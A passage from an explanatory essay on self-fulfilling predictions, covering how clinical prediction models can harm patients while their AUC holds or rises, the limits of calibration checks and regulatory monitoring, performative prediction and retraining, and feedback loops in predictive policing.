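The odds still matter to many patients, and a hidden error can lead to the wrong choice even by the patient's own standards. Suppose a patient thinks surviving with severe disability would be half as bad as recovery would be good, and counts death as zero. If treatment offers an 8% chance of recovery and a 30% chance of survival with severe disability, the expected value of continuing is 0.08 − 0.15 = −0.07, so withdrawal is better for him. If the chance of severe disability is only 10%, the expected value is 0.08 − 0.05 = +0.03, so continuing is better. Doctors who rely on a record that puts his chance of recovery at zero would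 recommend withdrawal in both cases.

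## How a harmful prediction model can keep or improve its accuracy score

The nerve test used after cardiac arrest gives a yes-or-no result. Many other medical predictions come from statistical models, which give each patient a probability of some outcome, such as surviving for six months. Doctors often set a threshold and treat only the patients on one side of it. Sometimes they treat those at highest risk, such as by giving cholesterol-lowering drugs to people likely to have a heart attack. When a treatment is scarce or burdensome, they may reserve it for patients who are likely to do well. For example, doctors use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

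Researchers usually judge such a model by its discrimination, meaning how well it ranks patients. The common measure is the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that the model gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect ranking would get 1. Only the ranking matters, so a model that halved all its probabilities would keep the same AUC.

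A model can harm patients while its AUC stays the same or even rises, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. Experts commonly advise hospitals to keep measuring the AUC once doctors are using a model, but this check can miss the harm.

### The radiotherapy example

In one example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts have advised the centre to treat fewer people. It decides to keep radiotherapy for the patients likely to live longest, assuming the side effects are easier to justify for them. Researchers use the centre's old records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Fast-growing tumours are more aggressive, so the model gives patients who have them a lower chance of survival,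 and they no longer get radiotherapy.

Fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has stopped treating the patients who would benefit and is still treating the ones who would not.

The numbers below are illustrative. They assume 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and that radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing ones.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Survivors, slow-growing | Survivors, fast-growing | AUC |
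|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (before the model) | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.65 |
| Only slow-growing tumours (with the model) | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.77 |
| Only fast-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.65 |

At first, 90 patients survive and 110 die, which makes 9,900 possible pairs of one survivor and one patient who died. In 4,200 pairs, the survivor had the slow tumour and the other patient the fast one, so the model ranked them correctly. In another 4,500, both had the same kind of tumour and the same score. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of 6,450 out of 9,900, or 0.65. Once the centre follows the model, 70 patients survive and 130 die. Of the 9,100 pairs this makes, 5,400 are ranked correctly and 3,300 are ties, so the AUC rises to 0.77.

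So twenty more people have died and the model's score has improved. The centre should have chosen the policy in the last row, which spares half the patients a useless treatment and causes no extra deaths. A manager who compared the two new policies by AUC would pick the one with twenty extra deaths.

Even if survival with fast-growing tumours fell only from 30% to 20%, the AUC would rise to 0.71.

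The model was accurate about the patients in the old records. Those with fast-growing tumours did die sooner, even with radiotherapy. The centre went wrong by using a prediction of who would survive to decide whom the treatment would help. The old records could not show whom it would help, because everyone in them had been treated.

### Why the gap between the groups widens

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as it was before, and harmful if some group of patients has worse outcomes than under the earlier policy. Their definition of self-fulfilling is looser than King and Mertens's, which depends on what caused the outcome. A model that everyone ignores counts as self-fulfilling under the looser definition because its AUC stays the same, even though it has no effect on outcomes.

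The proofs apply to a deliberately simple setting. A single yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow growth, divides the patients into two groups. Before the model was introduced, doctors treated either everyone or no one. Now they treat only the group with the higher predicted probability of the outcome. The mix of patients stays the same, and the outcome is neither certain nor impossible in either group.

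In this setting, using the model can change treatment for only one group. If doctors used to treat everyone, they stop treating the low-scoring group. If they used to treat no one, they start treating the high-scoring group.

Now suppose the treatment makes the predicted outcome more likely in both groups. Taking it away from the low-scoring group lowers that group's already lower rate of the outcome, and giving it to the high-scoring group raises that group's already higher rate. Either change widens the gap between the groups, so the model is self-fulfilling.

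A wider gap between the two groups must raise the AUC. With two groups, the AUC is the average of the sensitivity (the share of patients with the outcome who are in the high-scoring group) and the specificity (the share of patients without the outcome who are in the low-scoring group). In the radiotherapy example, the sensitivity is at first 60 of 90 survivors and the specificity is 70 of 110 deaths. Stopping treatment for fast-growing tumours moves twenty patients from the survivors to the deaths, which raises the sensitivity to 60 of 70 and the specificity to 90 of 130. If the treatment instead makes the outcome less likely in both groups, the same reasoning applies in reverse and the AUC falls.

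A second result is that a model harms a group if it leads doctors to withdraw a treatment that was helping that group, or to add one that hurts it. The other group's outcomes don't change, so harm to one group also lowers the average outcome across both groups.

Neither this second result nor the first depends on the model's earlier accuracy. A high AUC on old records, or on records from other hospitals, does not show that using the model will help patients. Yet some guidelines and reviews, cited by van Amsterdam and colleagues, treat predictive accuracy as enough to justify adding a model to standard care.

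A model's accuracy can contribute to the harm. Suppose a hospital has long given one group of patients worse care than others. An accurate model will predict worse outcomes for them. If doctors then withhold an effective treatment because it seems futile, these patients will again do worse than others. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on predictions that alter what they predict, warns that such feedback loops can entrench bias against marginalised groups. It also notes that earlier work on fairness mostly assumed the data would not change.

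### Eight cases and one rule

A rising AUC does not always mean that the model is harmful. Van Amsterdam and colleagues list eight cases, which differ in whether the predicted outcome is good or bad, whether doctors used to treat everyone or no one, and whether the AUC rose or fell. Each row here covers two of them.

| Predicted outcome | Earlier policy | Whose treatment changes | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
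|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (such as survival) | Treat everyone | Worse outlook, loses treatment | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Good | Treat no one | Better outlook, gains treatment | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Bad (such as a heart attack) | Treat everyone | Better outlook, loses treatment | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Bad | Treat no one | Worse outlook, gains treatment | Harmful | Beneficial |

All eight cases follow from whether the gap in outcomes between the two groups of patients widens or narrows. A rising AUC means the gap has widened, so if the model changed treatment for the patients with the worse outlook, their outcomes got worse, and if it changed treatment for those with the better outlook, their outcomes improved.

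The second row might describe a new and scarce treatment that doctors give to the patients most likely to survive. The treatment helps them, which widens the gap in survival between them and other patients and raises the AUC. In the third row, doctors might take a preventive drug away from low-risk people, who then have more heart attacks. This harm lowers the AUC.

If a hospital deployed a model without proper testing, someone can use this table afterwards to work out whether the model probably did harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues don't recommend the table for evaluating new models. They prefer a trial in which only some caregivers get the model.

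### Helpful models that lose accuracy

The last row includes the "beneficial self-defeating" case. Suppose a model predicts heart attacks in two groups of 100 patients, none of whom take a preventive drug. In the high-risk group, 40 patients would have a heart attack, compared with 10 in the low-risk group, so the AUC is 0.70. Doctors then start giving the drug to the high-risk group.

| Heart attacks among 100 high-risk patients | Heart attacks prevented | AUC |
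|---|---|---|
| 40 (no drug) | 0 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 35 | 0.41 |

The more heart attacks the doctors prevent, the less accurate the model seems. If they lower the high-risk group's heart attack rate to that of everyone else, the model seems no better than chance, and if they lower it further, the model seems worse than chance. A hospital that followed the usual advice might then retire the model and stop giving the drug. Probably nobody would still be measuring the AUC, but it would return to 0.70 as the heart attacks returned.

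This makes it hard to interpret a poor score from a model that doctors are already using. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention a 2021 evaluation of a widely used commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A low AUC in an evaluation like that could mean that the model works badly in new hospitals, or that doctors responded to its alerts and saved people. The score alone is not enough to tell which is true, and it would be a mistake to assume the flattering explanation just because it is possible.

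One model's success can also make another's predictions less accurate. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes a study, led by the physician Akhil Vaid, which found that when hospitals acted on models' predictions, they changed the conditions the models were trained under, often for the worse. This affected other models as well as the one in use. A sepsis model could therefore lose accuracy because doctors were following a kidney model.

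*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025), a review in *The Lancet Digital Health*, distinguishes two kinds of feedback loop in intensive care: positive loops, which reinforce the original prognosis, and negative loops, which make successful treatment look like an error in the model. Despite extensive research, few of these models have improved outcomes for patients, and neglect of treatment effects is a major reason, according to the review.

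The distinction is useful as long as nobody takes "positive" to mean harmful and "negative" to mean helpful. Doctors can reinforce a prognosis by withdrawing life support from a patient who would have recovered, but also by giving a scarce treatment to the patients most likely to survive. In the table of eight cases, the AUC rises in four, two of which are beneficial, and falls in the other four, two of which are harmful.

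### What calibration can reveal

Unlike the AUC, calibration depends on the size of the predicted probabilities. In the radiotherapy example, the model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 30% chance of survival, which was correct while they were being treated. After the centre withdrew treatment, only 10 in 100 survived. Chance alone would produce a shortfall that large about once in 600,000 tries. The 60% forecast for patients with slow-growing tumours remained correct.

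Anyone who checks the forecasts for each group will therefore see a clear error. Using the model lowered survival to 10%, which fits the prediction that most of these patients would die but is below the 30% survival rate the model predicted.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a theorem about this. Suppose a model is calibrated on the old records, and doctors then treat the two groups differently because of it. It will stay calibrated only if, in each group, either the treatment did not change or the change made no difference to the predicted outcome. The proof rests on a simple equation for each group:

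change in outcome rate = change in the share treated × effect of the treatment

A model that is calibrated on the old records gives each group a score equal to its old outcome rate. If the model is still calibrated after deployment, that score must also equal the new outcome rate. The outcome rate therefore hasn't changed, so at least one of the factors whose product gives the change must be zero. The argument also assumes that the two groups have different scores, because otherwise a loss in one could offset a gain in the other.

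They conclude that a model which is calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. This is a little too strong, because the theorem covers only the outcome the model predicts. If the centre had used the model to treat only fast-growing tumours, survival would have stayed at 60% and 30%, and the model would have stayed perfectly calibrated. Using it this way would also have spared 100 people the side effects of a treatment that did not help them, which was why the centre wanted to treat fewer patients.

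The theorem shows that self-fulfilling predictions can give a warning. King and Mertens's argument works best for predictions that simply come true or fail, like the prognosis that Hans would not recover. A probability can also be wrong because it is not extreme enough. If a model was calibrated before use, and its use changes how often the predicted outcome happens, then in this setting it must lose calibration in at least one group. Researchers have to assess calibration to find this error, and they do so much less often than they assess discrimination.

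Anyone who finds a gap between forecast and outcome still has to interpret it. In the theorem's setting, only treatment changes, so the gap is exactly the effect of deployment, which here is a loss of twenty percentage points in survival. If survival had instead risen to 50%, the model would be just as badly calibrated, but deployment would have helped patients. In a real hospital, lower survival than forecast could also mean that sicker patients had started to arrive or that some other part of their care had got worse.

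The signal also depends on how doctors treated patients before the model was introduced. Suppose they had already stopped giving radiotherapy to some randomly chosen patients with fast-growing tumours, and researchers built the model from those records.

| Fast-growing tumours treated before the model | Survival the model predicts for them | Survival after deployment | AUC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
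| All | 30% | 10% | 0.65, then 0.77 |
| Half | 20% | 10% | 0.71, then 0.77 |
| None | 10% | 10% | 0.77, then 0.77 |

In the bottom row, the model is calibrated before and after deployment, and its AUC stays the same. The theorem holds because deployment changed nothing. But twenty patients in every hundred with fast-growing tumours are still dying for lack of radiotherapy, and neither calibration nor AUC can reveal this. The situation is similar for the tests used after cardiac arrest, because doctors were withdrawing life support based on poor test results long before anyone used those patients' records to build a new model.

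A model that was wrong at the start can pass a calibration check after deployment. Imagine a centre where all patients with fast-growing tumours get radiotherapy and 30% survive, but a model gives them a 10% chance of survival. The centre's past records would show the error. If the centre follows the model and stops giving these patients radiotherapy, and 10% then survive, the model becomes perfectly calibrated. A hospital that bought the model and checked it only after deployment would find no fault. This is very close to Merton's original definition, in which a false belief leads to behaviour that makes it true.

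Calibration is therefore a partial safeguard. It can expose the harm if the model was previously calibrated on patients who were getting the treatment, but not if the old records already reflect the harm or nobody checked the model against them.

### Simulations and the limits of the setting

To see whether the effect in the radiotherapy example needs unusual conditions, van Amsterdam and colleagues calculated the results under thousands of combinations of assumptions. One group made up either 20% or 50% of the patients. Having the feature multiplied the odds of the outcome by between 1.1 and 2.5. Treatment multiplied or divided those odds by up to 2.5, and its effect could differ between the groups by up to the same factor. For each combination, they computed the AUC before and after deployment and whether patients ended up worse off.

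Harmful self-fulfilling models appeared without extreme treatment effects, and also when the effect was similar in both groups. It is enough that doctors stop giving the patients with the worse outlook a treatment that was doing them some good. The model doesn't have to pick out exactly the wrong patients, as it does in the radiotherapy example. In some combinations the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

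Many of these combinations involved treatments that harm people on average, which regulators would be unlikely to approve. When the researchers kept only treatments that help on average, several of the harmful cases disappeared, but others remained. In some of those, doctors had treated no one before and then began treating high-risk patients. The model is harmful in these cases only if the treatment hurts high-risk patients while helping low-risk ones. For example, an operation might help fairly fit patients but be dangerous for frail ones.

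These calculations use assumed effects and no patient data. They show that the problem can arise under ordinary conditions, but not how often it arises in hospitals.

Real models usually combine many features, most of which vary by degree. Doctors rarely treated everyone or no one before the model was introduced, and they don't always follow a threshold. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave these complications to later work. The basic mechanism probably still applies in many cases, since taking an effective treatment away from patients with a poor outlook will tend to widen the gap between them and other patients. But with more than two groups, a change in treatment can reorder them, and the table of eight cases may then be wrong.

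They also mention that a model can harm patients whom it cannot tell apart from others. Suppose radiotherapy raises survival from 20% to 40% in half the patients with fast-growing tumours and lowers it from 40% to 20% in the other half, because of a genetic difference that the model doesn't include. Overall survival is then 30% with or without treatment. Withdrawing the treatment leaves the AUC and calibration unchanged, although it halves the chances of survival for the patients whom radiotherapy would have helped.

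Their definition of harm is also narrow in two ways. It covers only the predicted outcome, so a small loss of survival counts as harm even if patients would accept it to avoid severe side effects. It also compares the new policy only with the old one. In a pandemic, a hospital without enough ventilators cannot keep its old policy of treating everyone, so a model that helps it decide who gets a ventilator should be compared with other ways of deciding.

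### What regulators ask about

The AUC can rise when a model harms patients and fall when it helps them, so a regulator who monitors only predictive performance could approve harmful models and withdraw helpful ones. Van Amsterdam and colleagues looked for this problem in guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and from the European Medicines Agency. The FDA's principles for machine learning called for monitoring after deployment but seemed to focus mostly on predictive performance. The European agency's paper on AI in the development and use of medicines recommended monitoring only predictive performance.

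The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) has a similar emphasis. It asked how developers and hospitals measure AI-enabled devices in real use, including how they identify and manage "performance drift", for example by "detecting changes in input and output". In the radiotherapy example, neither the input nor the output would change. The centre would see the same mix of tumours and the model would give them the same 60% and 30%, even though the number of survivors would be different.

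Besides accuracy, the FDA asked which measures of safety and effectiveness people use and how they incorporate clinical outcomes into model updates. In *Request for Comments*, Newberger (2025) took the agency's main concern to be whether devices stay safe and effective, which is broader than whether their predictions stay accurate. But the FDA's list of possible causes of performance drift includes changes in clinical practice, patients and data, and omits the possibility that the device itself changes patients' outcomes. The FDA also asked how clinicians' use of a device affects its performance, which is almost the reverse of asking how the device affects their patients.

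The FDA has been slow to produce formal guidance. In January 2025 it published a draft on managing AI devices over their whole life, including monitoring after deployment. According to MedTech Dive, an agency official said in 2026 that the final version was still planned. The FDA did finish guidance in August 2025 on plans that let manufacturers change a device after approval. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that these plans include performance requirements for the changes and that the guidance is not binding.

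In August 2026 the FDA issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or other open-ended output. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA wants manufacturers to consider how they will keep a device accurate, relevant and reliable after deployment. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards. That would make the choice of what to monitor more important.

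Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) does allow for stronger evidence, describing tests that range from checking a device against old patient data to studying it prospectively in use. One option in between is shadow deployment, in which a device runs on current patients without influencing their care. Its predictions can't fulfil themselves, so the test measures their accuracy fairly. But the radiotherapy model would pass with an AUC of 0.65 and perfect calibration, because the patients with fast-growing tumours would still get radiotherapy.

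## What happens when a model is retrained on outcomes it influenced

When a model's forecasts stop matching outcomes, its developers usually retrain it on newer data. This removes the mismatch but can leave its cause in place. Retraining would have lowered the radiotherapy model's forecast for fast-growing tumours from 30% survival to 10%, and those patients would still have gone without treatment. Forecasts and outcomes would then agree, so nobody would see a sign of error.

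### A forecast that settles at 50

An invented example shows how this happens. A newsletter forecasts attendance at a weekly market, and people like to go when they expect a crowd. Counting visitors in hundreds:

attendance = 10 + 0.8 × forecast

The forecaster doesn't know this formula. She forecasts 20 in the first week, and from then on she forecasts whatever the attendance was the week before. Attendance that first week is 26, so she forecasts 26 and gets 30.8, then forecasts 30.8 and gets 34.64. Each week her forecast moves a fifth of the remaining distance towards 50. By week 17 she forecasts about 49.2 and misses by 17 people out of nearly 5,000. A forecast of 50 would be exactly right, because 10 + 0.8 × 50 = 50. A forecast that is correct once people have reacted to it is called self-consistent, or a fixed point.

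She might now conclude that the market draws 5,000 people whatever anyone says. This is false, but as long as she forecasts 50, no new figures will contradict it. The table compares her belief with the truth and with a third possibility, in which people avoid crowds.

| How attendance depends on the forecast | Forecast 40 | Forecast 50 | Forecast 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (her belief) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
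| 10 + 0.8 × forecast (the truth) | 42 | 50 | 58 |
| 90 − 0.8 × forecast (people avoid crowds) | 58 | 50 | 42 |

She only ever sees the middle column.

The climb from 20 to 50 is some evidence against her belief, but she can easily explain it as a growing market that has now levelled off. Even studying the old figures carefully might not help, because her forecast was always the previous week's attendance. The figures would look the same if people ignored the newsletter and went because they had seen a crowd the week before. To tell these explanations apart, she would have to publish a forecast that differed from the previous week's attendance.

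### Stable models and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out the general theory. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that the name comes from the philosophy of language. "I promise" is a performative utterance because saying it makes the promise.

Perdomo and colleagues describe a model by its parameters θ, the numbers that determine its predictions. They then define a map D from models to data, where D(θ) is the data that people will generate once model θ is in use. In the market example, θ is the forecast and D(θ) is an attendance of 10 + 0.8θ. The developer usually doesn't know this map and sees only the data that her current model produces.

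There are two ways for a model to do well on such data:

- A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would predict better on the data it has produced. Retraining leaves it unchanged.
- A model is *performatively optimal* if its error on its own data is at least as low as any other model's error on the data that *that* model would produce.

Anyone with enough data from a stable model can check that it is stable, but checking that it is optimal is much harder because it requires knowing how people would have reacted to all the other models.

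Retraining doesn't always lead to a stable model. Suppose attendance were −10 + 1.2 × forecast. A forecast of 50 would still be exactly right, but a forecast of 51 would lead to attendance of 51.2. Using 51.2 as the next forecast would lead to 51.44, and attendance would keep climbing. A forecast of 49 would set off a decline. The forecaster in the first example reached 50 because each change in her forecast moved attendance by less than the change itself.

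Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this condition, using three quantities. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit. They measure this movement by the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another, as if it were a pile of soil. The other two quantities describe the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise. The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and the strong convexity γ is the least amount by which the loss must curve upwards. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

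ε < γ/β

and each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. For the market forecaster, who minimises squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. Her ε is 0.8, which is why the remaining distance shrinks by a fifth each week.

Without these conditions, retraining can fail even in simple cases. Suppose drivers choose a road whenever an app forecasts less than a 50% chance of a jam there, and this causes a jam. Otherwise, the road stays clear. If the app forecasts 0%, the road jams. After retraining on that outcome, the app forecasts 100% and the road stays clear, so the next retraining returns the forecast to 0%. No stable forecast exists. Other systems have several stable points.

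Even when retraining reaches a stable model, another model may predict better. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In a version with borrowers and illustrative numbers, there are two equally large groups, and 70% of one and 30% of the other would default if forecasts had no influence. Each ten points that a forecast is above 50% raises the default rate by two points, perhaps through higher interest, and each ten points below 50% lowers it by two.

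| Model | Forecast for the high-risk group | Share who then default | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct if forecasts had no influence | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Performatively stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Performatively optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable model is perfectly calibrated. The optimal model's predictions are exaggerated, but they have lower error because they cause more high-risk borrowers to default and more low-risk borrowers to repay, and extreme outcomes are easier to predict. "Optimal" here means only that the predictions have the smallest error, so a bank that wanted its customers to repay would not choose a model this way.

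Stable and optimal models are close when the influence is weak. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under conditions similar to those for convergence, the distance between them is at most a constant times ε. This bound compares only the models' parameters, and so indirectly their prediction errors, and doesn't show that either model is good for the people it describes.

The framework also has a gap, because its map describes what happens under each possible model but not what happens when nobody uses one. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the framework therefore can't define the effect of deploying a model. For the market, the formula gives an attendance of 10 if the newsletter forecasts zero visitors. It doesn't give the attendance if the newsletter prints no forecast, and that might be 10, 30 or any other number.

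### Beliefs that are right about everything observed

Economists have a similar idea called self-confirming equilibrium, which Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced in 1993. In such an equilibrium, each player in a game chooses what seems best given her beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are right about everything the players observe while they play this way. The beliefs may be wrong about how others would respond to moves that nobody makes.

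Suppose a baker wants to open a stall at the market but believes the baker already there would start a ruinous price war, so she stays away. In fact he would have shared the trade with her, but she never finds out because she never opens the stall.

Her false belief costs her money every week, but the forecaster's doesn't make the forecasts any worse, because it is wrong only about forecasts she doesn't publish. It could still cost the market's organisers money. If they share her belief, they might close the newsletter to save printing costs and then find the square half empty.

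An economist would expect the baker to open the stall if the baker thought the chance of success justified the risk. Ordinary retraining provides no such reason to experiment, because it only finds the model that best fits the data already collected.

### One officer and two neighbourhoods

The market forecaster sees the attendance every week, but police software may get data only from the places where it sends officers. *When Predictions Shape Reality* separates these two situations, following a classification by Pagan and colleagues. In an outcome feedback loop, decisions change the outcomes used in the next round of training, as the lender's high interest rates did. In a model feedback loop, decisions determine which cases enter the data, as the lender's refusals did.

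Data are easier to correct when a model has affected how often outcomes were observed than when it has affected the outcomes themselves. If the only problem is that police visited one street more often than another, an analyst can adjust for the number of visits. But if every borrower with a low score paid a high interest rate, adjusting for the number of loans won't show how those borrowers would have done at a lower rate.

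Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, use an urn of coloured balls to explain how the policing loop works. One officer covers neighbourhoods A and B. Red balls stand for crimes recorded in A and black balls for crimes recorded in B. Each day:

1. Someone draws a ball at random, notes its colour and puts it back.
2. The officer goes to A if the ball was red and to B if it was black.
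3. If the officer discovers a crime there, someone adds another ball of the same colour. Otherwise the urn stays the same.

The share of red balls is both the estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to A the next day. The model assumes that officers find crime at the true rate wherever they go, which favors the software. It also assumes that patrols don't change how much crime there is.

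Suppose first that the two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate. If the urn begins with one ball of each colour, its long-run share of red balls is equally likely to be anything between 0% and 100%. Half the time, one neighbourhood ends up with more than three quarters of the patrols purely because of early luck. A longer history makes luck less important but preserves any imbalance already in the records. An urn that starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones will usually settle between 50% and 70% red, although the correct share is 50%.

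If the crime rates differ at all, the urn model eventually sends nearly all patrols to the area with more crime. With rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share of the patrols approaches 100%, while a fair allocation would give it about 52%.

For rates this close, this alarming result is a poor guide to what would happen within anyone's lifetime, because the process is so slow. In a rough calculation that ignores chance, the number of red balls would have to grow about 3.5 billion times over before an urn that starts half and half became 90% black. Early luck and old imbalances would matter far more in any real city. The loop can move much faster if the software stops using old records, as predictive policing software does. But dropping old records also means that chance can remove the last ball of one colour, after which no officer goes back to that neighbourhood.

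Calls from residents weaken the feedback loop because they arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. They don't remove it, because officers still discover a disproportionate share of crimes in the places they visit most.

The correction that Ensign and colleagues propose is simple. When the officer discovers a crime, someone draws a second ball and adds the new one only if the second ball's colour differs from the first. The more often officers visit a neighbourhood, the fewer of its discovered crimes then count. Suppose the officer spends 90% of days in A, and both neighbourhoods have a crime rate of 10%:

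| Over 1,000 days | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 900 | 100 |
| Crimes discovered | 90 | 10 |
| Share of records kept | 10% | 90% |
| Records kept | 9 | 9 |

The uncorrected records suggest that A has nine times as much crime. The corrected ones show that the neighbourhoods are equal.

This throws away 82 of the 100 records. Ensign and colleagues mention an alternative from survey statistics, which keeps every record but gives less weight to those from heavily patrolled places. Both methods require officers to keep visiting both neighbourhoods, because if nobody goes to B, there are no discovered crimes there to keep or weight.

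### Oakland's drug records

In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated what would happen if police in Oakland, California, used a program called PredPol to look for drug crime. After a crime in one place, PredPol raises its forecast for that place for a while, much as an earthquake raises the expected number of aftershocks. Lum and Isaac gave it Oakland's police records. For comparison, they used public health data to build an artificial population of likely drug users. According to Ensign and colleagues, the program kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved well away from the estimated pattern of drug use.

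Ensign and colleagues used the same data for their urns. They compared the neighbourhood that had the most recorded incidents to the one that had the second most, and then to one chosen at random.

| Neighbourhood | Past recorded incidents | Estimated drug-use incidents per day |
|---|---|---|
| Most records | 609 | 3.69 |
| Second most | 379 | 2.82 |
| Chosen at random | 7 | 2.36 |

The first neighbourhood had 87 times as many recorded incidents as the random one but only about 1.6 times as much estimated drug use. This gap existed before any simulated software had used the records.

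Based on the estimated rates, the first neighbourhood should get 56.7% of the patrols when paired with the second and 61.0% when paired with the random one. Ensign and colleagues ran each urn 1,000 times, with each run lasting 1,000 simulated days and each ball having a 1% chance of removal per day to imitate forgetting. The urns moved towards sending every patrol to the first neighbourhood when they used discovered crimes alone, but came close to the right shares with the correction.

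The results were much less extreme when residents' reports counted as much as officers' discoveries. Ensign and colleagues' formula then gives the first neighbourhood about 60% of the patrols in the first pairing and 66% in the second, which is only three to five percentage points too high. This result depends on residents in every neighbourhood reporting crime at the true rate, which is the most doubtful assumption in the model.

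The researchers also tested a version of PredPol in 300 simulated one-year runs. Its allocations varied widely from run to run. When they filtered the discovered incidents before feeding them to the model, the allocations stayed around the right level, though they were still noisy.

These simulations show how the loop could work in Oakland, but not that it happened there. The "true" rates are estimates of drug use, and an allocation that matches them is fair only if police should look for drug use in proportion to how much of it there is. Ensign and colleagues also warn that real crime reports are noisy and skewed by area and type of crime, so their correction might fail. If people in one neighbourhood distrust the police and report half as many of their burglaries, correcting for where police patrol won't reveal the unreported burglaries.

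In the urn example, the software's estimates can go wrong as it learns, even though it has no bug and officers record only real crimes. The police captains' software, by contrast, never learned from their figures, and its bug stayed the same.

### When a pilot group reacts differently from everyone else

Organisations often try a model on a small group before using it widely. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) ask how much organisations can learn from such a trial when participants react to the predictions. In their worst case, the sample "deceptively" fulfils the predictions while the wider population does the opposite.

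The market formula illustrates this. Suppose the publisher first tries the newsletter in one town, where attendance is 10 + 0.8 × forecast. In the other towns people dislike crowds, and attendance is 42 − 0.8 × forecast. A forecast of 20 brings 26 visitors in either place, so the towns look alike at first. After months of retraining in the pilot town, the forecast settles at 50 and is exactly right there. The publisher then releases the newsletter everywhere with that forecast, and attendance in the other towns is 2. The forecast is off by 48 in those towns, where the original forecast of 20 would have been off by 6.

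Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on how large a model's error can be when it is retrained on outcomes it influenced. Part of the possible error comes from ordinary sampling and shrinks as the sample grows. Another part depends on the share of the sample that changed in response to predictions. A larger sample doesn't reduce this part if the same share changes, and repeated retraining can make it grow. They describe this as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

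One study used German employment records covering 1975 to 2017 to show the size of these limits. Job centres can use forecasts of long-term unemployment to decide who gets training, which may help those people find work. Among 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816, or 3%, had some change in their records within 14 days. A model retrained on this group was guaranteed, with 95% confidence, to have an error on the wider population no more than about 0.30 above its error on the training data. The 3% whose records changed accounted for 0.29 of that. This possible gap is large, since a model that gave everyone a 50% chance would have an error of 0.69 on the same scale.

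This gap is only a possibility. Rodemann and colleagues had no records of real predictions, and they present the calculation as an illustration. They didn't find that the model did this badly or that German job seekers deceived anyone. Self-fulfilment also isn't the natural worry in this example, because training that works makes a forecast of unemployment wrong.

They advise keeping the model trained before anyone reacted and using the later data to estimate how strongly people will react to it. This gives the best guarantee when little is known about the wider population, but not always the best forecast. If every town reacted like the pilot town, the forecast of 20 would miss by 6 and the retrained forecast of 50 would be exact.

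### Which results hold for realistic models

The original convergence theorem requires a loss that curves upwards everywhere, like a bowl. Some simple models have one, including the regularised logistic regression in the German example. A neural network's loss generally doesn't curve this way as its parameters vary.

*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) gets around this by assuming that people react to a model's predictions, not its parameters. This is also more realistic, since a borrower sees an interest rate and not the numbers inside the bank's model. The loss then has to be bowl-shaped only as a function of the predictions, which is much easier for a neural network to satisfy. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, retraining still converges under this assumption if people's reactions are limited enough. They also report a weaker result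 for smooth losses that are not bowl-shaped. Training can then approach a model that small adjustments would barely improve on its own data, although a very different model might do better.

So retraining can reach a stable point for realistic models too, at least in theory, but the bigger practical difficulty may be time. The market forecaster needed 16 rounds to get within 1 of the stable forecast, and each round took a week. A bank may have to wait years to see whether borrowers default. At three years per round, the same process would take 48 years, and the economy would change in the meantime. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider repeated retraining feasible only where data are cheap to obtain, which in practice often means a simulation. A real model may therefore never reach a stable point while it is in use, and would still produce some errors that a careful developer could notice.

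The claim that a stable model is nearly optimal is less secure. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that it can fail even when the map from models to data is simple, and that retraining methods are then provably worse than others. Finding the optimal model directly requires knowing the map, or at least making good guesses about its form.

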